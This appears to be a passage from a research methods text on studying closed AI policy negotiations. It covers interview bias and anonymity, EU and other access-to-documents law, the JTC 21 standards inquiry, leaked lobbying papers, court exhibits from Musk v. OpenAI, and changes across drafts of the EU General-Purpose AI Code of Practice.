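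A worse problem arises when people refuse interviews because of what they believe. The eight industry negotiators who think companies weakened the text have the most to fear from their employers, so all eight might decline. The four who agree to be interviewed would then all deny that companies weakened it. The unweighted figure would be 8 out of 14, or 57%, which is too high, and the weighted figure would be 27%, which is too low. Interviewing more industry negotiators who are willing to talk would not help.

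Weighting also requires knowing who took part in the negotiations, which is impossible if the participant list is closed. And it can't represent a group in which everyone refused to be interviewed, because there are no interviews to weight.

Interviews reveal little about what share of the people in a room held a belief unless the researcher makes assumptions about those who refused to talk. If 9 of 14 interviewees held the belief and the other 46 people in a room of 60 refused, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 92%. This wide range is a good reason to use interviews mainly to establish what happened. An account from one person who saw the chair delete a clause is more useful than a percentage, although that person may be among those who refuse.

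Researchers can learn from refusals to be interviewed if they record them. A useful log would give each person's type of employer, the date of the refusal and any reason given. If everyone at one company declines within a week in nearly the same words, the company has probably told them to. That is evidence about how the company handles information, but not about what it said in the talks. Former employees may provide some of the missing information, within the legal limits on what they can say.

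In *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, Tuncel (2025) argues that the people a researcher could not interview are often as informative as the ones who talked. Few studies give readers enough detail to judge this. Tuncel examined 145 articles based on elite interviews, published in 13 leading political science journals from 2000 to 2023. About 71% did not discuss how the researchers recruited interviewees, and about a quarter did not give the number of interviews.

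### How a job description can identify a source

People who would refuse to speak under their own names may agree to less. Researchers and journalists use several levels of attribution, roughly as follows:

| Agreement | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|
| On the record | The person's words, name and employer |
| Background | The person's words with an agreed description, such as "a national official" |
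| Deep background | The information, without quotations or any description of the source |
| Off the record | Nothing, although it may suggest questions for others |

People use terms like "off the record" differently, so the researcher and the source should spell out what they mean before the interview starts. A negotiator who says "off the record" may only mean "don't use my name". If the researcher takes the phrase literally, they leave out a valuable fact they could have used. If they instead assume a looser meaning than the source intended, they publish something the source thought was secret.

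Wei and colleagues collected consent forms by email and asked for consent again at the start of each interview. They asked separately for permission to record, to use quotations, and to publish a description of the person's role. The separate question about the description is important because a person's role may reveal more about their identity than a quotation does. "A congressional staffer" could describe thousands of people, but most AI negotiations involve much smaller groups.

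The Code of Practice had thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, whose names are public. If one of them gave a confidential interview, describing them as "one of the Code's chairs" would leave thirteen candidates. Adding that they worked on copyright would narrow the list to two, and adding that they were at a German university would leave only Alexander Peukert. Even narrowing it to two is unsafe, because each copyright chair would know which statements were not their own and could attribute them to the other.

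Small details in a quotation can also reveal who the speaker is. Everyone who was at the meeting would know who said "I warned them about this on the Tuesday before the third draft." The researcher may have to remove the date, although it might be what makes the quotation useful as evidence about cause and effect.

Leibowicz identified participants only by code and sector. But the study also names the institutions that took part in the two processes, and lists only three media organisations, the BBC, CBC and The New York Times. A reader can therefore narrow any quotation from a media participant to three employers. That may be acceptable for remarks about deepfakes, but it would be much riskier if a participant had accused another organisation of bad faith.

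Anonymity is common in elite interviewing. About 70% of the articles Tuncel reviewed concealed interviewees' names, but around 88% gave no reason for their choice. Without a reason, readers can't tell whether the source risked losing their job or the researcher withheld the name out of habit. Confidential interviews are also harder for others to check.

Software adds another risk. Field and colleagues removed the names from their transcripts before giving them to Claude, but a transcript without names can still contain details that an interviewee's colleague might recognise. Since the companies under study also make the tools researchers use to transcribe and sort interviews, it seems sensible to tell interviewees whose systems will process their words.

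### What access may cost the researcher

Interviewees with scarce information can ask for something in return. The mildest request is to see quotations before publication, which Field and colleagues offered to all their participants. Checking quotations with participants catches errors, lets them point out details that would identify them, and probably persuades some people to take part who would otherwise refuse.

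Letting interviewees review their quotes also allows them to soften what they said. An interviewee may say that a company "killed" a testing requirement and later change this to "raised concerns about" it. Readers see only the second version, which suggests a much weaker kind of influence. A researcher can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that interviewees may correct facts and remove identifying details but not soften their opinions. The researcher can also state in the article how many people asked for changes and what kind they requested.

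Letting the company review the whole manuscript is more intrusive, because the company can then object to the conclusions and to what other people said. Its comments are fairly harmless if the researcher can ignore them, but if the company can veto the article, the published version will contain only what the company could accept.

Secrecy agreements can also make it harder for researchers to use what they learn from other sources. A researcher might sign one to read a company's internal notes on a negotiation, then hear the same story from a government official a month later. The company may claim that the story came from its notes, and the researcher would have to prove otherwise, possibly by exposing the official. Researchers can sometimes do better to decline the notes and remain free to use what others tell them.

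Funding raises a less direct problem, because a researcher who expects to need a company's goodwill for the next project may go easy on it without being threatened. During the study, Leibowicz worked full-time at Partnership on AI, which gets part of its funding from companies. Leibowicz disclosed this, did the research outside working hours as an Oxford doctoral student, and reported that the organisation had no editorial control. Disclosure lets readers allow for the possible bias but doesn't remove it.

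Researchers have to weigh these drawbacks against the alternative, which is often no interview at all. Wei and colleagues avoided company conditions by not contacting anyone who worked for an AI developer, so no current employee could tell them how the companies saw their own actions.

### Anonymous sources in the press

Journalists can interview some people who would never agree to take part in a university study. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' most powerful unreleased models were safe to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. The report also described a debate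 over whether to keep future models for internal use only.

This reporting is valuable for studying safety commitments because companies may decide what they will promise in internal debates like these, long before they meet a government. An academic would find it very hard to get two dozen people to describe such debates within weeks. The number of sources makes it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the dispute. In the replies relayed by Daily Sabah, neither company denied that the debate was taking place. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back releases. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

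The word "many" is much harder to interpret because readers don't know how many employees the reporters approached, how many refused, or how the sources divided between the two companies. "Familiar with internal discussions" could also include former staff, contractors or investors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* notes that the report does not name the employees. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* changed "many employees" to "some employees". Nobody can say which word is more accurate without knowing how many people work at the two companies and how many of them hold the view.

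Even a careful reporter would struggle to estimate how many employees are worried. If 25 sources each said that ten colleagues shared their worries, they might all mean the same ten people, or 250 different ones. Employees who are alarmed about their employer also have a stronger reason to call a journalist than those who think everything is fine. This is refusal bias again, in a group of unknown size.

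Field and colleagues spoke to seven current company employees, apparently far fewer than Axios did. But they reported how they found people, how many they invited, and which answers came from which kind of employer, so readers can see how little the sample can represent. Newsrooms rarely publish such details, partly because a list of job types could help an employer identify a source.

Researchers can still use each kind of interview to inform the other. An academic who reads that staff disagree about internal-only models can ask named officials whether a company raised the idea in a particular negotiation, and when. The officials may refuse to answer, but one might remember an email about it.

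## Documents: access requests, leaks and court exhibits

An email written the week of a negotiation has a big advantage over an interview a year later, because its author did not yet know how the talks would end. Researchers can request such documents from a public body under an access law, get them through a leak, or find them in court files.

### Four tests for a document

In his 1990 book *A Matter of Record*, the sociologist John Scott proposed four tests for documents: authenticity, credibility, representativeness and meaning. The AI Office's minutes of a provider workshop are a good example of a document to apply them to.

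A researcher tests authenticity by checking that the AI Office wrote the minutes and that the copy is complete. Credibility depends on whether the note-taker was in the room, took care, and had any reason to soften the account. Representativeness concerns the documents the researcher doesn't have. The Office might have released these minutes because nothing much happened at that workshop. Meaning is often the hardest to settle. "Some providers expressed concerns" could refer to one mild question or a threat to walk out, and an outsider may not know which one officials usually mean by the phrase.

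| Test | Access request | Leak | Court exhibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Rarely in doubt | Hard to check without exposing the source | Strong, since the other side can object |
| Credibility | Officials know that outsiders may read their minutes | Lobbying papers exaggerate | Private emails are often frank |
| Representativeness | Lacks what the exceptions cover and what nobody wrote down | Lacks what did not suit the leaker | Lacks what neither side needed |
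| Meaning | Deletions and official jargon | Little context | Private shorthand between people who know each other |

### How EU access law works

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It covers what an institution has written and what it has received from others, so a company's letter to the AI Office counts. Applicants don't have to give a reason. The procedure has four steps:

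1. The applicant describes the documents precisely enough for officials to find them.
2. The institution has 15 working days from registration to answer, and can take 15 more in exceptional cases.
3. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the applicant has 15 working days to file a confirmatory application, which obliges it to look again.
4. After a second refusal, or more silence, the applicant can sue in the EU General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU bodies but can't order them to do anything.

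An institution can refuse a request only on grounds listed in the regulation, and if an exception covers only part of a document, the institution has to release the rest.

| What the exception protects | Can an overriding public interest defeat it? |
|---|---|
| Security, defence, international relations, economic policy | No |
| Privacy | No, but names can come out if the applicant shows a need for them |
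| Commercial interests, including intellectual property | Yes |
| Court proceedings, legal advice, inspections and audits | Yes |
| An institution's own decision-making, if release would seriously undermine it | Yes |

The privacy exception can prevent researchers from learning who attended a meeting. In 2010 the EU Court of Justice let the Commission black out the names of five people who had attended a meeting about British beer rules, because the beer importer that requested the names had not shown why it needed them. A researcher who wants names should therefore explain the need in the request, even though no explanation is required for the rest of the document.

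Companies and campaigners also disagree over the commercial exception. In May 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, criticised the Commission for refusing to assess whether it could release a risk report by the social media platform X. According to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*, the Commission relied on a broad presumption against disclosure and argued that it couldn't judge which parts were commercially sensitive. Anjinho replied that judging this was part of its job under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission had already declined to follow her recommendation, so her finding of maladministration did not lead to the report's release. AI providers also give the Commission safety documents, and it could well make the same arguments for withholding those.

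### American and British law

Anyone in the world can make a request under the American or the British freedom of information act. Both laws set a first deadline of 20 working days. American courts can order an agency to release a record, and in Britain the Information Commissioner can do so, subject to appeal.

The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, the courts or the president's closest staff, which seriously limits its use for studying the 2023 White House commitments. White House Office emails generally become open to requests five years after an administration ends, which means January 2030 for the Biden administration. Until then, researchers can request records from agencies that were consulted, such as the Commerce Department. The act's exemption for internal deliberations usually doesn't cover letters from companies lobbying on their own behalf,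 but its exemption for confidential business information may.

A British department can refuse a request if finding the material would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work under the rules. A request for "all emails about the Bletchley Park declaration" would probably exceed that limit. A request for "comments by companies on the draft declaration, October 2023" has a better chance, although the department could still cite exemptions for policy-making or international relations.

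None of the three laws gives a right to documents that only a private company or a private standards body holds.

### The request for JTC 21's minutes

Corporate Europe Observatory tested the EU's access law on the AI standards committee, JTC 21. It began with plain questions, which the European Commission answered on 8 January 2025. The Commission wrote that data protection and copyright ruled out sharing the committee's minutes and membership list with the general public. It added that it had access to the list, which named more than 200 experts, and acknowledged that industry was still in the majority. A week later, Commission officials met two people from the Observatory.

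On 12 May 2025 the Observatory made a formal access request for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21 and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was drafting the standards on risk management and quality management. DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, replied on 28 August, more than fifteen weeks later. The law allows about six weeks, even with an extension. The department said it "does not receive agendas and minutes directly" and neither held nor had access to documents giving the experts' affiliations.

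This seems at first to conflict with the January letter. The European Commission later explained to the Ombudsman that the documents are stored on a platform owned by CEN and the international standards body ISO. Five officials from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act, and a few colleagues elsewhere, can open JTC 21's folders with personal logins.

If the membership list names no employers, as the Commission says, the request for affiliations would have failed under any reading of the law, because an institution need not create a document it doesn't have. The request for the minutes is harder to decide. Regulation 1049/2001 applies to documents that an institution has drawn up or received and has "in its possession". The Commission can argue that possession means having a copy in its own files, since otherwise every database its staff can log in to would be open to requests. The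 Observatory could answer that officials read these minutes as part of their job, and that a public body shouldn't be able to escape the law by reading documents on somebody else's server. Both arguments have some force. If an official had downloaded and saved a set of minutes, the Commission's position would be much weaker.

Nobody ruled on the point. The Observatory did not file a confirmatory application, so the Commission never had to issue a final refusal that a court could review. The group had already complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before the answer arrived.

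### What the inquiry brought out

In its complaint about the missing minutes, the Observatory also argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission should make their drafting as open as the work of its own expert groups. That would mean publishing minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and making consultants name their clients.

European Ombudsman Anjinho opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect several sets of documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She also quoted the Commission's statement in its January letter that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. The EU Court of Justice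 had held in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016 that the Commission must monitor this work in detail. The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete and accepted that it had duties before, during and after the drafting.

The Commission's reply, dated 12 February 2026, is probably the most useful public document on its dealings with the committee. In it, the Commission disclosed that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, checking, for example, whether the wording left "room for arbitrary choices" and whether the tests were reproducible. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also said that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on how they involve different groups.

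Given these details, a researcher could make better requests than the Observatory did, asking for the officials' written comments from the February 2025 review, the six-monthly reports, and any notes officials took at Working Group 2. The Commission wrote or received all of these, if they exist, so it could hardly say that only the standards bodies hold them. It might still refuse to release them, but it would have to name an exception.

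The Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude people from companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. This is a decent argument against copying the conflict rule, but not against publishing who the experts work for. On publication, the Commission objected that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

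### The argument from *Public.Resource.Org*

The national members of CEN and CENELEC sell copies of standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to some harmonised standards. The Commission refused the request in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright, and the General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling, as Fortuna (2024) reported, and found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

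The Observatory read the judgment as support for opening up the drafting too. The Commission drew nearly the opposite conclusion, in these steps:

1. The Court ordered disclosure because harmonised standards form part of EU law, owing to their legal effects.
2. A standard has those effects only once the Official Journal cites it.
3. Drafts therefore aren't part of EU law, and minutes, agendas and experts' contributions aren't either.
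4. So the judgment creates no overriding public interest in releasing them.
5. Releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, so the Commission must refuse.

The first four steps are a fair reading of the judgment. The fifth draws its conclusion too quickly, because there can be an overriding public interest that the judgment didn't mention. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about how the Commission would handle requests for these documents and whether it had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

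The claim of commercial harm is also stronger for some documents than for others. Someone with a leaked late draft might not buy the finished standard, but an agenda or a list of employers would hardly replace it. The standards bodies may have better, non-commercial reasons to keep agendas and employer lists private, such as letting experts speak without worrying about their employers' reputation.

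### The decision of November 2026

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it properly reviews the content of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve more of civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions.

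Two days later her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The result was mixed for the Observatory. The Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but gave it non-binding advice to be more transparent. Whether the public has a right to the minutes remains undecided.

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's monthly update, reports that the Official Journal has now cited the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. By the Commission's own reasoning, that standard is now part of EU law. It comes from Working Group 2, whose minutes the Observatory wanted. In response to the next request, the Commission can still argue that minutes never become law, but it can no longer add that the standard they concern has no legal effect.

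### The names behind the Code of Practice

The Commission organised the drafting of the Code of Practice itself, so it could not say that the papers belonged to someone else. In December 2025 an academic studying public participation asked it for the names of the researchers and other experts, other than the chairs, who had contributed to the Code. The request also covered lists of participating organisations, survey results from the drafting, submissions on systemic risk, and papers describing the support provided by two consultancies, Intellera and Wavestone.

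The Commission registered the request on 8 December, extended the deadline to 29 January 2026, and missed it. On 10 February it proposed a "fair solution", the regulation's term for an informal agreement over a very large request. Under the proposal, the applicant would explain the purpose of the request and cut it to 15 documents.

The applicant objected that no law sets a limit of 15, and sent a revised list based on the types of document the Commission had said it held.

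| Documents | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Lists of participating organisations and of all participants | 2 |
| Minutes of workshops | 5 |
| Presentation on how the Commission selected applicants | 1 |
| Progress reports, final report, contract and similar papers | 8 |
| Feedback on the three drafts | 998 |
| Submissions to the opening consultation | 427 |

The list contains about 1,440 documents, and the offer was limited to 15, or roughly 1% of them. The first four rows, which include no submissions, already add up to 16. The applicant offered to drop the two lists if necessary, and to take only the general feedback and consultation responses that dealt with safety and security.

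The Commission then sent three more replies with a total of 17 attachments. Some of these may be cover letters, and a single file can contain hundreds of submissions, so the number of attachments is a poor measure of how much the Commission released. It didn't say in its covering messages whether it had included the names of individual experts.

Even so, other researchers can learn from the exchange that the Commission holds a list of all participants and five sets of workshop minutes, which lets them make a short, precise request. If a researcher can have only 15 of almost a thousand feedback forms, it makes sense to get the list of participants first and choose from it. Fifteen forms that officials picked would be nearly useless for describing what participants wanted, and fifteen that the researcher picked for their famous names would be little better.

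Delays like this one are common, according to journalists who depend on the same law. On 28 October 2026 fifteen media outlets and press freedom groups wrote to the Commission's president about what they called a "silent crisis" of late answers, questionable refusals and heavy redactions. UA.News' *15 organizations urge European Commission to improve access to documents* (2026), relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that they also accused the Commission of failing to keep some important documents. The signatories weren't neutral, since they included EUobserver, which was in a dispute with the Commission over 17 documents about Gaza. But the complaint about record-keeping matters to researchers, because an appeal can't recover a deleted message.

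### Lobbying papers in the hands of campaigners

People who leak documents don't apply the exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001. They have reasons of their own for choosing what to pass on.

On 30 April 2025, between the third draft of the Code and the final text, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published an investigation called *Coded for Privileged Access*. It drew on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. According to Kroet's (2025) summary for Euronews, its main findings were that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced AI.

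According to the Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU in a confidential paper from early 2025.

The paper is probably authentic. In July 2025 Meta's Joel Kaplan publicly accused the Code of "over-reach", almost the same word the paper uses. That match also makes the leak less revealing than the label "confidential" suggests, since Meta's private position on the Code was apparently close to its public one. The paper is excellent evidence of what Meta told the people it was lobbying, but poor evidence that the draft really threatened innovation, or even that Meta thought so, because lobbyists have a strong incentive to exaggerate burdens.

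The biggest problem is that the quoted papers may not be representative. The insiders who talked may have been the ones most unhappy with the process, and the campaigners then chose which of the insiders' papers to quote. Suppose the campaigners had seen 40 corporate demands, of which the drafters had met ten. An article describing only those ten would be accurate but would leave readers thinking that companies got whatever they asked for. There is no sign that the two groups did this, but both exist to expose corporate influence, and a paper in which a company accepted a strict rule would have added little to their story. Groups like these could help by publishing how many papers they obtained and releasing as many in full as they can without endangering their sources.

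Lobbying papers are not enough to show that companies weakened the Code, since many others also commented on the second draft. Meta refused to sign the final text, but it may have won some concessions and wanted more, or it may have won very little. By the time the investigation came out, the US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to object to the Code, as Kroet reported. Any later softening could therefore be a response to the US government, the companies, or both, and an investigation that set out to study Big Tech is likely to attribute most of it to the companies.

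The finding about unequal access is much better supported, because the Commission itself announced the workshops for providers. Their fairness is still disputed. Peukert defends them, while the European Writers' Council calls the procedure flawed.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl followed up in June 2025 with a complaint to the Ombudsman. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported their allegation that consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they also said the Commission had failed to respond when they raised this. The contract and progress reports the academic requested six months later could help to test the allegation. A conflict of interest would matter more if these documents showed that the consultants had summarised the feedback for the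 chairs than if they showed that the consultants had only booked rooms and sorted feedback forms.

### A paper from three governments

Another leaked document may explain why the Code exists. In November 2023, a few weeks before the final talks on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose AI models. Reuters and the news site Euractiv obtained it. The three governments opposed binding rules on the models themselves and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish basic information about their models and would face no sanctions at first.

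Peukert infers that the idea of a code of practice came from this paper. The timing fits, since neither the Parliament nor the Council had asked for such a code in its opening position, and negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, publicly welcomed the agreement between the three countries, so the paper's authenticity isn't a problem.

But the idea was not new. The Commission's 2021 proposal encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for lower-risk AI systems, and the EU had had a code of practice on disinformation since 2018. An official looking for a compromise could have borrowed the idea from either.

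The three governments' paper proposed codes as a substitute for binding duties, whereas the Act made the Code a way of complying with them. If the negotiators did take the idea from the paper, they used it to implement the kind of duties the three governments had been trying to avoid. Perhaps that was the deal, with one side getting the duties and the other getting a flexible, industry-friendly way to meet them. The leaked paper can't confirm this, because it contains only an opening demand.

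The working tables from the last weeks of the trilogue should show when a code first appeared in the compromise column and what was there before. Since the *De Capitani* judgment, the institutions can't rely on a general presumption of secrecy for such tables, and the talks ended long ago. An access request for the November and December 2023 versions therefore has a reasonable chance of success. The tables may still not identify who suggested the new wording.

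### Emails that a lawsuit made public

Lawsuits can reveal documents from private companies, which access laws don't cover. In the discovery stage of American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Most of these stay private, but exhibits filed in court usually become public unless the judge agrees to seal them.

The best-known example in AI is *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing the company and its leaders of betraying its original mission. Musk's lawyers filed many of the founders' old emails, and OpenAI published others on its website to support its version of events.

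The emails record a negotiation over governance. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, or adding one to it, because they needed far more money for computing power. That September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). In the same email they questioned why Sam Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive. Musk replied that they could either leave and start something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay.

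The emails contain a dated demand, objection and threat, written by people who had no idea that a court would read them. A researcher would rarely get this much from an interview. Both sides had copies, so a forged or altered email would soon have been exposed. But the writers were trying to persuade each other, and Sutskever and Brockman may have stressed the danger of one person controlling AI partly because it sounded more dignified than saying they didn't want Musk as their boss.

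The emails became public through a lawsuit, which limits what researchers can learn from them. Musk's lawyers needed evidence that the founders had promised a non-profit. OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that Musk had favoured a for-profit company, provided he controlled it. The public record therefore contains a lot about money, control and corporate form. The founders may have argued just as hard about how to test dangerous systems, but emails on that subject would have become exhibits only if they helped one side's case. Counting exhibits is therefore a poor way to judge the founders' priorities.

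In court, an opponent can correct some selective disclosure. If one side files half of an email exchange, the other can produce the rest, and American rules of evidence let it insist that the court consider both halves together. Nobody has that right when campaigners publish a leaked paper. Even in court, a side will correct the record only if it gains by doing so. Musk now runs a rival AI company, xAI, so he and OpenAI may both prefer to keep some subjects out of court, and neither would file an old email that embarrassed them equally. Each side can also withhold its lawyers' advice, which may include the frankest discussion of what a commitment would oblige the company to do.

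Voluntary safety commitments rarely lead to discovery, because a lawsuit needs a legal claim, such as a broken contract or a misled investor, and it is hard to see who could bring one over the Seoul pledges or the Paris Call. Researchers are more likely to find these talks mentioned in cases about something else. For example, a shareholder suing over misleading statements about safety might obtain the emails in which staff discussed what the company should promise a government. The exhibits in such cases would be worth searching for the names of the officials who ran the talks.

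## What public texts reveal about private bargaining

Most closed negotiations never lead to a leak or a lawsuit, but nearly all leave some public text. Researchers try to infer what happened in the meetings from successive drafts, consultation responses, final commitments, news reports and companies' later actions. This material costs little to collect, other researchers can check it, and nobody risks a job by supplying it. However, it is hard to infer how the parties bargained from the text alone, because very different negotiations can end in the same text.

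### Comparing drafts of the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice suits this kind of work because outsiders can read four versions of it. The first draft had 36 pages, and the second had 66 a month later. In March 2025 the chairs restructured the whole document. The main part of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 18 short commitments, two for all providers and 16 for providers of the most advanced models, with the detailed measures in separate documents. The final version has three separate chapters and 12 commitments in total.

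Readers can learn almost nothing from these totals about how strict the Code is. Some of the extra pages in the second draft contain numerical targets and boxes in which the chairs explain their changes. Drafters can also merge or split commitments, so the fall from 18 commitments to 12 doesn't mean that a third of the duties disappeared. Between the first two drafts, for instance, the chairs turned a single measure on mitigations into two commitments, one on safety and one on security.

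A researcher has to match provisions by content before comparing them across drafts. Software that highlights changed words helps within a paragraph, but if the chairs moved a paragraph, it may show the move as a deletion and an addition.

Counting the targets in successive public drafts can mislead researchers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed "potential" performance indicators, one of which would have had larger companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. The third draft has no indicators, and its chairs told readers not to expect any in the final text. A count would show that every target had been dropped, but the copyright chairs had moved features of some indicators into the code's measures. A researcher therefore has to check whether the duty behind each dropped target still appears in the text.

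### One safety rule in four versions

The rule on outside testing before a model's release is worth tracing across every version because companies and other participants wanted nearly opposite things from it.

| Version | What a provider had to do before release | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Ensure "sufficient" independent expert testing | None, but the chairs asked when testing would be unnecessary |
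| Second draft, December 2024 | Have qualified outsiders do parts of the risk assessment if it lacked the expertise, or couldn't show that the model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market | It could rely on its own assessment if an honest search found no qualified assessor |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Obtain independent external risk assessments, including tests of the model | The model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" |
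| Final text, July 2025 | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model | The model is at least about as safe as a suitable reference model, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator |

It is hard to say whether this rule became weaker. The first version had no exceptions, but "sufficient" testing could mean almost anything. The second covered fewer cases, but it defined a qualified assessor and required companies to give assessors enough time, information and access. The third made outside testing the default, which looks stricter but may have changed little in practice, because the second and third drafts both let a company avoid outside testing of a risk by showing that its model was safe enough.

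### What the parties had asked for

The explanatory boxes are the most useful part of the second draft for studying influence. According to the box on the outside assessment rule, providers had objected that there were still few qualified testers, that the rule could become a de facto system of prior approval, and that outside testing might be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants wanted it to be mandatory. The chairs wrote that they had addressed these concerns by specifying when a company needs an outside assessment, letting companies explain why they couldn't get one, and making clear that companies may reject an assessor's recommendations.

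The chairs gave the companies' demand as a reason for the change, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a match between a demand and a later change. The evidence is still incomplete, because the chairs didn't name the companies or say how many had objected. They also wanted companies to sign, so they had a motive to show that they had listened. And they gave a legal reason as well, their reading of Recital 114, an explanatory paragraph of the AI Act that allows for both internal and external testing.

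In the first draft, the chairs had already asked under what conditions outside assessment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary". They were evidently considering exceptions before anyone had commented on that draft, although they had held a workshop with providers three weeks earlier.

Germany's public lobby register contains an industry-side paper on the next round, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, whose text does not include a company name. Researchers can compare its requests with the third draft.

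| Request in the paper | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Drop fixed percentages of working time | A 10% target for larger companies | No performance indicators |
| Replace prescriptive security rules with outcome-based ones | Security level SL3, on a scale from the research institute RAND, plus long lists of measures | SL3 "or equivalent", with the measures in a separate document |
| Recognise ways of testing released models that don't need "non-restrictive" access | "Secure and non-restrictive access" for outside evaluators of closed models | A duty to facilitate outside assessments, with the details in a separate measure |

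The first request succeeded, at least on paper. On the second, the chairs kept the security level but added some flexibility. For the third, comparing only the main documents isn't enough, because the word "non-restrictive" could have been removed from the commitment but kept in the detailed measure.

The chairs noted in the second draft that few people had objected to the first version of the rule on testing after release. That version was vague. The second draft added non-restrictive access and a suggested 30-day deadline for granting it, and the industry paper then objected to the terms of access. A lack of complaints about a vague rule is therefore weak evidence that companies accept it.

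The register also records submissions to people other than the chairs. One entry, the Bundestag's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists a 102-page paper sent to the German economics ministry on 15 January 2025. The chairs met representatives of the member states the following week. If a German official had repeated a point from the paper at that meeting, the chairs might have remembered it as Germany's position.

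Industry groups acknowledged that the Code was changing in their favor. Twelve digital associations called the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), the German association Bitkom described the final Code as simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law, but still warned about bureaucracy. The praise is more informative than the complaints because lobbyists rarely gain by admitting that drafters have partly accommodated them.

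Critics of the industry describe the same months as a retreat. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the Code "was diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights became optional. That may be true of the human rights provisions, but the rule on outside testing became narrower in some respects and firmer in others. We can't safely infer from either case how the Code as a whole changed.

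### What consultation responses can add

The chairs received 336 survey responses on the second draft. A researcher with the full set could test whether changes to the draft followed one group's demands more than another's. Most research of this kind comes from the United States, because agencies there usually publish the comments they receive.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) started with 13,698 comments submitted to 40 US consultations on AI. They filed access requests for 146 that agencies hadn't published. They then dropped comments shorter than two pages, duplicates and material without usable text, which left 2,664. About 80% of the short comments came from individuals, so the results mostly concern organisations.

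Tran and colleagues used AI models to extract and help classify the sources that each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Companies may still influence regulators in private, and a company that can explain its technology to officials in a meeting has less need to put the evidence in a public comment.

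Their review of earlier work gives two reasons for caution when matching comments to final texts. Large computer-based studies find at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. And in a study of 854 federal rules, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments were not accompanied by any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, apparently to build a record that would hold up in court. An official's statement that "we considered industry's concerns" may therefore be very little evidence of industry influence unless the wording also changed.

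### Preference attainment

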